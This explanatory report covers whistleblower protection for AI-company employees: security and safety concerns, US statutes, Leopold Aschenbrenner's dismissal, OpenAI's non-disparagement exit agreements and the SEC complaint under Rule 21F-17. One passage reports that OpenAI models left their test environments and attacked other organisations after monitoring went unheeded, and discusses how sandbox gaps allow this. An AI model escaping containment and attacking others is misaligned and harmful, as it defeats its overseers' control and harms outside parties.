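# Insider allegations of inadequate security at AI companies, and the legal protection of those who make them

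## Security concerns, reporting channels and the basic tests of protection

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, current and former employees of several AI companies have alleged that their employer guarded its models, code or test environments poorly, or neglected the harm its models could do. Some told a manager or the board, some a regulator or a court, and some a newspaper. Whistleblower law determines whether the company may punish them for it. In the United States that law is a patchwork, much of it written for other industries. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), mentions federal statutes for railway workers and for people who pack food, but AI workers have no federal statute of their own.

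### What insiders can see

A model's weights are the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

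Code and research notes are also worth stealing, and they are harder to secure than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but RAND researchers point out in a follow-up study that the ideas behind a model exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. For example, five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, according to a story NDTV ran in late 2026 as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Anyone with access to the code could therefore read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. Both accounts can be true, but outsiders cannot check either.

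*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also reported that it was unclear whether leading developers use several known protections for model weights, including access controls and systems for detecting disloyal insiders. An employee with an ordinary login can sometimes check in a minute whether access to the weights is restricted, by trying to open the file.

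Employees also know how well the company isolates its tests. Developers test new models in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted connections, to keep them from reaching real systems. Whether the isolation works depends on details such as which network addresses the sandbox can reach and whether anybody reads the logs. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of such tools, and that staff often modified them without always testing the changes. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

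A company may also turn down a warning. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described e-mails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models left their test environments and attacked other organisations. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The order of events does not establish that better monitoring would have stopped the models.

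### Security concerns and safety concerns

A security concern is a claim that outsiders, staff or AI systems under test could reach models, code, data or networks they should not. A safety concern is a claim that a model's behaviour or use could cause harm and that the company did not adequately test or restrain it. Leaving a harmless model's weights on an open server raises a security concern, for example, while a model that coaches users through making a pathogen raises a safety concern even if its weights are well protected.

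A model that leaves its sandbox during a test is both a security problem and a safety problem. A human intruder might have used the same gap in the network boundary, and the model's use of it is behaviour the test was meant to detect. The two OpenAI employees were concerned with both problems, since they wanted monitoring that would measure the models' capabilities and also secure the models.

Specialists tend to work on either AI safety or cybersecurity. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that the two communities work in parallel with too little contact. One result is that outside evaluators whom companies give access to unreleased models may keep that access indefinitely, because there is no standard procedure for withdrawing it. The distinction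 between safety and security also matters in law, because a statute that protects reports of dangerous model behaviour does not necessarily protect a complaint about file permissions.

### Where a report can go

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts disclosures by whether they go to the employer, a public authority, or anybody else.

An internal channel is a manager, a hotline or the board. Internal reports are the least harmful kind for the company, since it can fix the fault before anyone outside hears of it. But they identify the reporter to the people who set their pay and assign their projects. One AI employee in an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which are hard to prove in court. The company can also refuse to act on the report.

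An external channel is a regulator, an attorney general or a legislature. A report to one can expose the company to an inquiry it cannot drop, and perhaps a penalty, though the authority can keep the company's secrets confidential. The person reporting has to worry about breaching a non-disclosure agreement. LawAI notes that a broad agreement deters people even where a court might refuse to enforce it, and another employee in the survey believed that going to the government would have breached theirs. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Authorities can also be very slow. The federal workplace-safety agency spent nearly four years on an investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett.

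Public disclosure means telling the press, or anyone else who is neither the employer nor the relevant authority. It is quick, and a company cannot shelve a newspaper story, but it is the channel with the least protection. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) note that international good practice is to protect people who go public in cases of grave danger or long-ignored wrongdoing. They call such protection "unprecedented in the US" and do not recommend it there.

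Security concerns add a difficulty, because a public account of a vulnerability is useful to attackers. LawAI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one engineer. Wilson and colleagues think the fear for trade secrets may be overblown, because few whistleblowers on record have revealed any and a finding of substantial risk need not contain one. Their argument works better for safety concerns than for security concerns, since a useful report of a vulnerability has to say where it is.

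In practice, whistleblowers often report internally first and go outside later. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their career prospects (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). The sample is small and comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leave out employees whose managers fixed the problem quickly. The figures therefore probably overstate the risk of an ordinary internal report.

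### At-will employment and the burden of proof

In nearly every US state employment is "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. A whistleblower statute prohibits dismissing someone for reporting a fault. The company may still dismiss that person for another reason, so these disputes tend to depend on the company's motive. Companies do not cite whistleblowing in a dismissal letter. They give another reason, such as a reorganisation that eliminated the job or the employee's mishandling of confidential documents, and sometimes that reason is true.

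In an ordinary civil case, the person who sues has to prove the motive. A statute can divide the burden of proof differently, and Ganz and Koch recommend doing so in two steps. The employee first shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. If the report plainly played some part, and the evidence on whether the company would have dismissed the employee anyway is evenly balanced, the company loses. Ganz and Koch would add a presumption, modeled on a California law, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

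### Six questions for any statute

Whatever the industry, a whistleblower statute has to settle six things.

1. Whom does it cover? Employees, nearly always. Contractors, former staff, board members and outside evaluators depend on the wording.
2. What may they report? A violation of law, a danger to the public, or both.
3. To whom? Some statutes protect only reports to the proper authority, others also protect a word with the manager.
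4. On what belief? The usual standard is reasonable belief. It protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong, provided that someone of similar expertise in the same position would have believed it too.
5. What counts as retaliation? Dismissal and demotion, and under a broad definition also punitive transfers, withheld promotions and threats.
6. What remedy follows? Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* gives the usual set as reinstatement, back pay, damages and fees. A few federal statutes also pay a reward for valuable information.

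A report that meets the statute's conditions is a protected disclosure, and punishing the reporter for it is unlawful.

The usual remedies are poorly suited to employees of AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Existing statutes do not explicitly mention equity, although past cases suggest that a court would probably let an employee recover it. A foreign employee who loses their job may also lose their visa, and with it the chance to stay in the country and pursue the case.

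### Danger without illegality

Most AI security concerns fail the test of what a person may report. Bommasani and colleagues cite a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions which found that many of them centre on violations of law. California's general statute, which matters most for staff at the leading companies, is one of these. Yet a company may do something plainly risky without breaking any law, as in their example of one that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Weak security usually breaks no law either. A company can let hundreds of people read its weights, or leave an evaluator's password working for a year, without violating any statute, even if its engineers are alarmed. Law also tends to lag behind technology. LawAI notes that when the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it was not immediately clear whether what it did was illegal.

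Some legislators have tried to protect people who report a danger, even if no law has been broken. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. A Colorado bill, quoted in LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), would have protected AI workers who report a substantial risk even if the developer complies with every law. California's SB 53 now covers reports of catastrophic risk, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A proposed federal act would explicitly cover reports of security vulnerabilities.

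*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper about a hypothetical government-led programme to build very powerful AI, argues that a legal standard of "substantial and specific danger" is difficult to meet when experts disagree about how likely the harm is and when it might come. The standard is even harder to meet for security concerns. Readable weights create only a chance of theft, and theft creates only a chance of misuse, so a company's lawyer will question whether the danger is specific. The paper discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

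One argument for limiting protection is that most engineering teams include somebody who finds the access rules too loose, and a statute that protected every such complaint would turn ordinary disagreements into lawsuits. LawAI favours wider protection but still advised that the California report drop or qualify its wording on violations of internal company policy.

Courts in most states also recognize an exception to at-will employment that bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget that about 45 states have this exception, and that it should cover a person with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact of AI, even without proof of an actual violation. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states but are less optimistic, because courts have required whistleblowers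 to identify a specific statutory violation. The two views are closer than they seem, since a court can excuse a whistleblower from proving a violation but still require them to name the law at stake. Someone whose concern falls under no existing law may therefore be unprotected. LawAI adds that it is often difficult to predict whether the exception will apply, even with a lawyer's help, which makes it risky for employees to rely on.

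### An engineer and a readable file

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that trains frontier models is looking for an old log when she finds the weights of an unreleased model in a folder that 600 colleagues can read. She writes to her manager, who says the permissions will change after the launch. She then writes to the state attorney general. Seven weeks later the company dismisses her for poor performance, and she forfeits shares worth more than her salary. Her state's whistleblower statute protects reports of violations of law but does not mention reports of danger.

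The statute covers her because she is an employee, but it might well not if she worked for an outside evaluator. She reported to the right recipients if the statute, like California's, accepts reports both to the company and to a government agency. If managing permissions was her job, the company could argue that her message to the manager was routine work and not a disclosure. Ganz and Koch call this "duty speech" and want statutes to protect it expressly. Dismissal is retaliation under any definition, and seven weeks is short enough to suggest a link to her report. Under the two-step rule, the company would need convincing evidence of poor performance, and a glowing review from the previous spring would weaken its case. If she won, she could ask for her job and back pay, but her claim to the shares would be open to dispute.

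None of this protects her unless she reported a violation of law, and no American statute caps the number of people who may read a company's weights. Among the experts RAND interviewed, some insisted on limiting access to the low tens, while others thought so drastic a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Reasonable belief would help her if she had misread the permissions and only six people could open the file, because a competent engineer might make that mistake. It does not help when no law prohibits what she reported. The company could still win even if it conceded every fact in her account, including that it dismissed her for the report.

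Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the company had told investors that only a few people could access the weights, she would be reporting a possible deception, and securities law might protect her. If she worked in California and could reasonably connect the open folder to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, SB 53 might protect her. If she had gone only to a newspaper, the company might have closed the folder within the day, but she would almost certainly have had no claim under any of these laws.

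## The 2023 OpenAI security memo and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was formed to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. That year he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI could not keep its secrets from foreign governments, and he later gave it to board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the memo was a major reason, which OpenAI denies.

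### The memo and the intrusion

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the memo's title was "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a November 2026 story in The Indian Express. The title implies that a lab whose research China can steal is doing China's research for it. Aschenbrenner described the memo in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had thought OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, and he says most of them found it helpful.

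By his account, a "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. He did not name the incident. Only one intrusion at OpenAI that year has a detailed public record. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, in an article that also ran as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The newspaper's two sources said that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, while OpenAI maintains that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

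*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a Times article republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was acting privately, without known links to any foreign state, and so did not regard the breach as a national security matter. When the story came out fifteen months after the meeting, a spokesperson told TechRepublic that the company had found and fixed the underlying problem (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

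The intrusion supports the memo's warning about theft of technical secrets better than its warning about theft of model weights. An outsider, apparently acting alone, was able to read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but the intrusion did not show that anyone could copy the weights.

Whether Aschenbrenner wrote his memo before or after the breach is less clear than most retellings suggest. The Times reports that he sent it after the breach, and treats his podcast remark as an allusion to that breach. He says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident and sent it to the board afterwards. But he also told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date on which the first part of an employee's equity vests, usually a year after joining. If his cliff was the usual one, he joined no earlier than the spring of 2023, around the time executives were telling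 staff about the hack, and could hardly have written an internal memo weeks before it. He may have meant another incident, or one of the accounts may have the dates wrong. The interview transcript does not settle the question. It has a footnote, but only to note that an earlier link there pointed to the wrong incident. The order matters because a memo written before the breach would have been a warning that the breach bore out, while one written afterwards would have been a reaction to something the board already knew about.

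### The warning from HR

Aschenbrenner says that within days of sending the memo to the directors, he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about it. The board had apparently been pressing executives about security. Human resources (HR) then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says an HR employee called it racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

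Aschenbrenner is the only source for the warning and the remark. Employers normally document formal warnings, so a court could easily have checked whether he received one. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, as the Times article noted, so Chinese spying was certainly a delicate subject for the company. That might explain some discomfort with the memo, but not a warning for showing it to directors, whose job is to oversee the company.

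During the interview, Patel said in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, which many companies would dislike. Aschenbrenner conceded he had probably been annoying about security and not always diplomatic. Former colleagues who spoke to Goldman (2025) for *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* remembered him as abrasive in meetings, though others admired his readiness to take on neglected work. He says OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him, which, if true, makes poor performance an unlikely reason for his dismissal.

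In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Nearly all employees signed a letter calling for his return. Aschenbrenner did not sign, despite what he describes as pressure to do so. By the end of the year he therefore had at least two possible sources of friction with the leadership, his security report and his decision not to sign the letter.

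### Two accounts of the dismissal

The Information first reported in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

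Aschenbrenner gave his version to Patel two months later. He said a chat with a company lawyer quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on how much security artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can) would require. The lawyer also asked whether the government should be involved, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. The company then spoke to some of his colleagues and searched his digital records, where it found the leak.

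Aschenbrenner says the leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security preparations AGI would require. By his account, he had written it in a day, more than six months earlier, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he pressed OpenAI on what was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider those dates secret because OpenAI had already announced a four-year horizon for its superalignment work. He also says colleagues routinely shared safety ideas with outsiders.

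He also recalls some lesser charges. OpenAI accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank whom he had told that AGI would become a government project. But his central claim is that OpenAI told him when it fired him that the security memo was the reason the document led to "a firing and not a warning." When Patel asked him to be precise, he said that the earlier HR warning was what had counted.

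OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about this account for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The statement, as the Times printed it, does not address the HR warning or the alleged remark at the dismissal.

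Both parties agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns inside the company, that he sent a document to people outside it, and that OpenAI gave a leak as its reason for firing him. They disagree about whether the document was confidential and whether the memo contributed to his firing. Aschenbrenner is the only public witness to the conversation in which OpenAI supposedly admitted that it did.

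Izmailov's dismissal slightly supports OpenAI's account, because he was dismissed on the same kind of charge and no public report links him to a security memo. How strongly it does so depends on what he shared, which is not known. If the lawyer did ask the questions about loyalty, they support Aschenbrenner's account, because they have little to do with tracing a leaked file. Aschenbrenner stood to gain from attention, since his account came out alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI, and the launch of a hedge fund. But he had written the memo the year before, so he did not invent his concern about security for publicity.

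### Where the law stood in April 2024

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covered Aschenbrenner because he was an employee in the state. It protected internal reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and a director would probably qualify. The HR warning, as well as the dismissal, might have counted as retaliation, given the consequences he says it had.

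The claim would have failed, or come close to failing, because of what he reported. The statute requires reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation, and it is hard to name one that a company breaks by guarding its own research badly. Breach-notification laws deal with personal data, and OpenAI says the hacker took none from customers. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about serious cyber incidents, but OpenAI was private. Federal export controls did not list model weights at the time.

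Aschenbrenner might have had an unusually good case on motive. California already used the two-step burden of proof, and employees seldom have direct evidence on either step. If OpenAI did tell him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned, and he could prove it with notes or a witness, he would have had direct evidence on both. The state's 90-day presumption would not have helped him, because he gave the memo to the board in 2023 and OpenAI did not fire him until April 2024.

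He could also have sued under the public-policy exception to at-will employment. California courts require the policy to benefit the public and to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the state's supreme court rejected such a claim from a manager fired after warning his employer that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzlement. The court thought the warning served only the employer's private interest. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about a memo urging it to protect its trade secrets. Aschenbrenner would have answered that the theft of advanced AI by a foreign state endangers the whole country. That argument is stronger than Foley's, but he would still have had to base it on a constitutional provision, statute or regulation.

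Federal securities law offered Aschenbrenner little protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of fraud on shareholders, but mainly at listed companies. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Aschenbrenner describes going to colleagues, executives and directors. Under either act he would also have had to point to a deception of investors, and a memo about weak security would be evidence of one only if the company had told investors that its security was strong.

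A less obvious legal claim could rest on sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which forbid employers to control their employees' political activities. According to the Times, Aschenbrenner considered his dismissal politically motivated, and he says OpenAI held his policy conversations against him. But a forecast that the government will take over AGI is not obviously political activity, and a court might have regarded the rest as an internal workplace dispute.

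None of these laws would have excused sending out the document. The Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity only for disclosures to officials or lawyers, and he sent the document to researchers. If sharing such papers was as common as he says, he could have argued that OpenAI enforced its rule selectively and used the leak as a pretext for firing him. That would have required other employees to testify that they had shared similar papers and kept their jobs.

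Aschenbrenner lost less from his dismissal than most people would have. Goldman reported that his fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. He had turned down OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because, he says, accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement.

### Changes in OpenAI's security oversight

OpenAI reorganised its oversight of security in the months after the dismissal. By early July 2024 it had a Safety and Security Committee to consider how to handle the risks of future technology. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, to its board, and he also joined the committee. According to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, he was appointed to improve protection against cyberthreats and make AI safer. Dane Stuckey became chief information security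 officer in October.

These steps fit what Aschenbrenner had asked for, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for taking them. The board had known about the intrusion since 2023. The two leaders of the superalignment team left within weeks of his dismissal and OpenAI dissolved the team, which drew attention to the company's handling of risk in general. Matt Knight, then the company's head of security, told the Times that it had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner said the memo led the board to question executives in 2023, and no one has attributed any other effect directly to it. Complaints continued after the appointments, with employees describing similar weaknesses to Reuters in 2026.

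## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the securities regulator

Aschenbrenner says he turned down OpenAI equity because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. In May 2024, a few weeks after his dismissal, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a stricter agreement, in which they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The promise covered criticism of any kind, so it deterred people with security concerns as much as those with safety concerns.

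### How the agreement worked

OpenAI employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity. They earn it in instalments and tend to regard each instalment as theirs once it has vested. But OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so to turn them into cash, employees had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for holders to sell.

OpenAI's termination papers for departing employees included a letter requiring them to sign a release of claims, which gives up the right to sue, within 60 days to keep any vested units. The papers also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, which forbade them to criticise the company, even truthfully. Signatories could not reveal that the agreement existed, so they could not warn colleagues about it or explain their own silence. Reporters could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or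 had promised not to voice them.

OpenAI gave nothing in return except the equity the person had already earned. A contract normally requires each side to provide something new, so a former employee could have argued that the agreement was void. OpenAI could have answered that its equity documents had always made vested units conditional on a release. Few people would have wanted to test that argument with most of their savings at stake.

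Departing employees also had little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. OpenAI resisted requests for an extension, and one of its representatives told an employee who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". California gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, so a week was close to the legal minimum.

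After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. He would still have owned his units but might never have been able to sell them. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

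Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on governance and safety, mostly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on the online forum LessWrong, because he had come to believe that the company was giving safety too little priority. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that he confirmed in a forum comment on 11 May that he had not signed the non-disparagement agreement. The equity he expected to lose, which news outlets estimated to be worth $1.7 million to $2 million, made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

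Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, although he was not yet sure what he would say. Most whistleblower statutes would have been little use to him, because OpenAI's threat applied to everyone who left, whether or not they had reported anything. A law against obstructing future reports fits his situation better.

Even after his refusal, he was only partly free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could say that he had lost confidence in the company but could not publish its internal research.

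Vox's first report, published on 17 May, referred to Kokotajlo's case. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours. OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he seems to have kept the units he believed he had given up. OpenAI itself has referred to people who did not sign, so the writer Zvi Mowshowitz probably overstated the case when he argued that the agreement had stayed secret because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Kokotajlo was the one who said publicly that he had not signed, and weeks later he helped to organise an open letter on the right to warn.

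### Who had signed the documents

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. AIWI traces the practice to 2017.

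On 22 May Vox published documents that complicated these apologies. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman's signature appeared three times on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Under those documents, former employees who did not sign a release within 60 days lost their vested units. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

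Altman may not have known about the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers and don't necessarily read every clause. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused.

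Whatever the executives knew, the company was using the provision. Its representatives were still citing the risk to equity in e-mails that spring.

### What OpenAI released people from

In a memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and non-solicitation terms, which usually forbid recruiting former colleagues. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and apologised for not doing so sooner.

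The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering a majority of past employees. AIWI cites a LessWrong post estimating that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts five who have publicly confirmed their release. The low count is weak evidence that others are still bound, because people OpenAI released had no particular reason to announce it.

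The memo left in place the confidentiality duties that employees had accepted when they were hired. OpenAI also made no commitment about tender offers in its answer to Vox. It said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

Kokotajlo's disclosure and the reporting that followed very probably caused these changes. Kwon said OpenAI had found the provision in April, but the company did not tell former employees they were free to speak until after the documents appeared in the press. The disclosure and reporting also affected a competitor, Anthropic. In July 2024, after a public discussion of Anthropic's severance agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing similar terms since 1 June. He added that it would not enforce the old terms and that people who had signed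 them could say so.

### The complaint of July 2024

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the law on selling shares and other investments. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, then sent a letter dated 1 July to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post made the letter public when it reported on it on 13 July. The firm said in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that the newspaper had obtained the letter from a source in Congress.

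The lawyers objected to four terms:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Read literally, they forbade an employee to tell the regulator anything unflattering.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone who asked for it would have identified themselves as a potential whistleblower.
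3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, so they could not show the SEC the clauses that might be illegal.
4. Employees gave up the right to whistleblower awards. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an eligible whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the penalties when a case brings in more than $1 million.

The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had imposed such terms as a condition of employment as well as of severance pay. They asked the SEC to investigate and to ensure that the company corrected its old agreements as well as its new ones. Otherwise, someone who had signed in 2021 might still believe they could not contact the government.

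OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied, in a statement carried by the trade publication Legal Dive, that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms answers the first of the four objections for employees who leave in the future. The whistleblower policy would help with the second and third only if employees knew that it overrode their contracts, and it does not address the waiver of awards.

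### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The complaint rested on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law. Under the rule, published in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may also talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers.

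A contract that discourages people from contacting the SEC can violate the rule even if nobody has suffered retaliation or kept quiet. The rule therefore suited the OpenAI case better than an ordinary whistleblower statute did.

The rule can apply to a company like OpenAI because it covers any "person", a term that includes companies, and is not limited to companies listed on a stock exchange. Private companies also sell securities. OpenAI must not deceive investors when it raises money from them, and an employee who thinks it has may want to tell the SEC.

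In September 2023 the SEC applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* called it the first such case against a privately held company. Monolith's separation agreements preserved the right to file claims with government agencies, but required some departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. According to the SEC (2023), this removed an important incentive to come forward. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The case resembles the fourth objection against OpenAI, and it suggests that a contract that waives awards can violate the rule even if it preserves the right to report.

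Penalties under the rule have varied enormously.

| Company | Year | Term at issue | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Employees needed the legal department's permission to discuss certain matters | $130,000 |
| D.E. Shaw | 2023 | No exception for the SEC in a ban on disclosing confidential information | $10 million |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | Waiver of whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
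| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Clients had to keep settlements and the underlying allegations secret | $18 million |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | Waiver of whistleblower awards | $148,000 |

KBR, an engineering and construction company, was the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* credits the case to one of the firm's own clients. The lawyers cited the case against OpenAI because the SEC penalised KBR even though it had agreed to correct its wording and contact people who had signed. OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would therefore not necessarily have protected OpenAI from a penalty.

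The Foot Locker case is the most recent of the five. *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports a penalty that came to $1,000 for each of 148 agreements. At that rate, 500 OpenAI agreements would have cost $500,000, which is trivial for a company then valued by investors at about $80 billion and less than the $1 million that an award requires. Monolith had 22 signatories and paid roughly $10,000 for each, a rate that would come to about $5 million for 500 agreements. The SEC has no fixed scale of penalties, so neither figure is a forecast.

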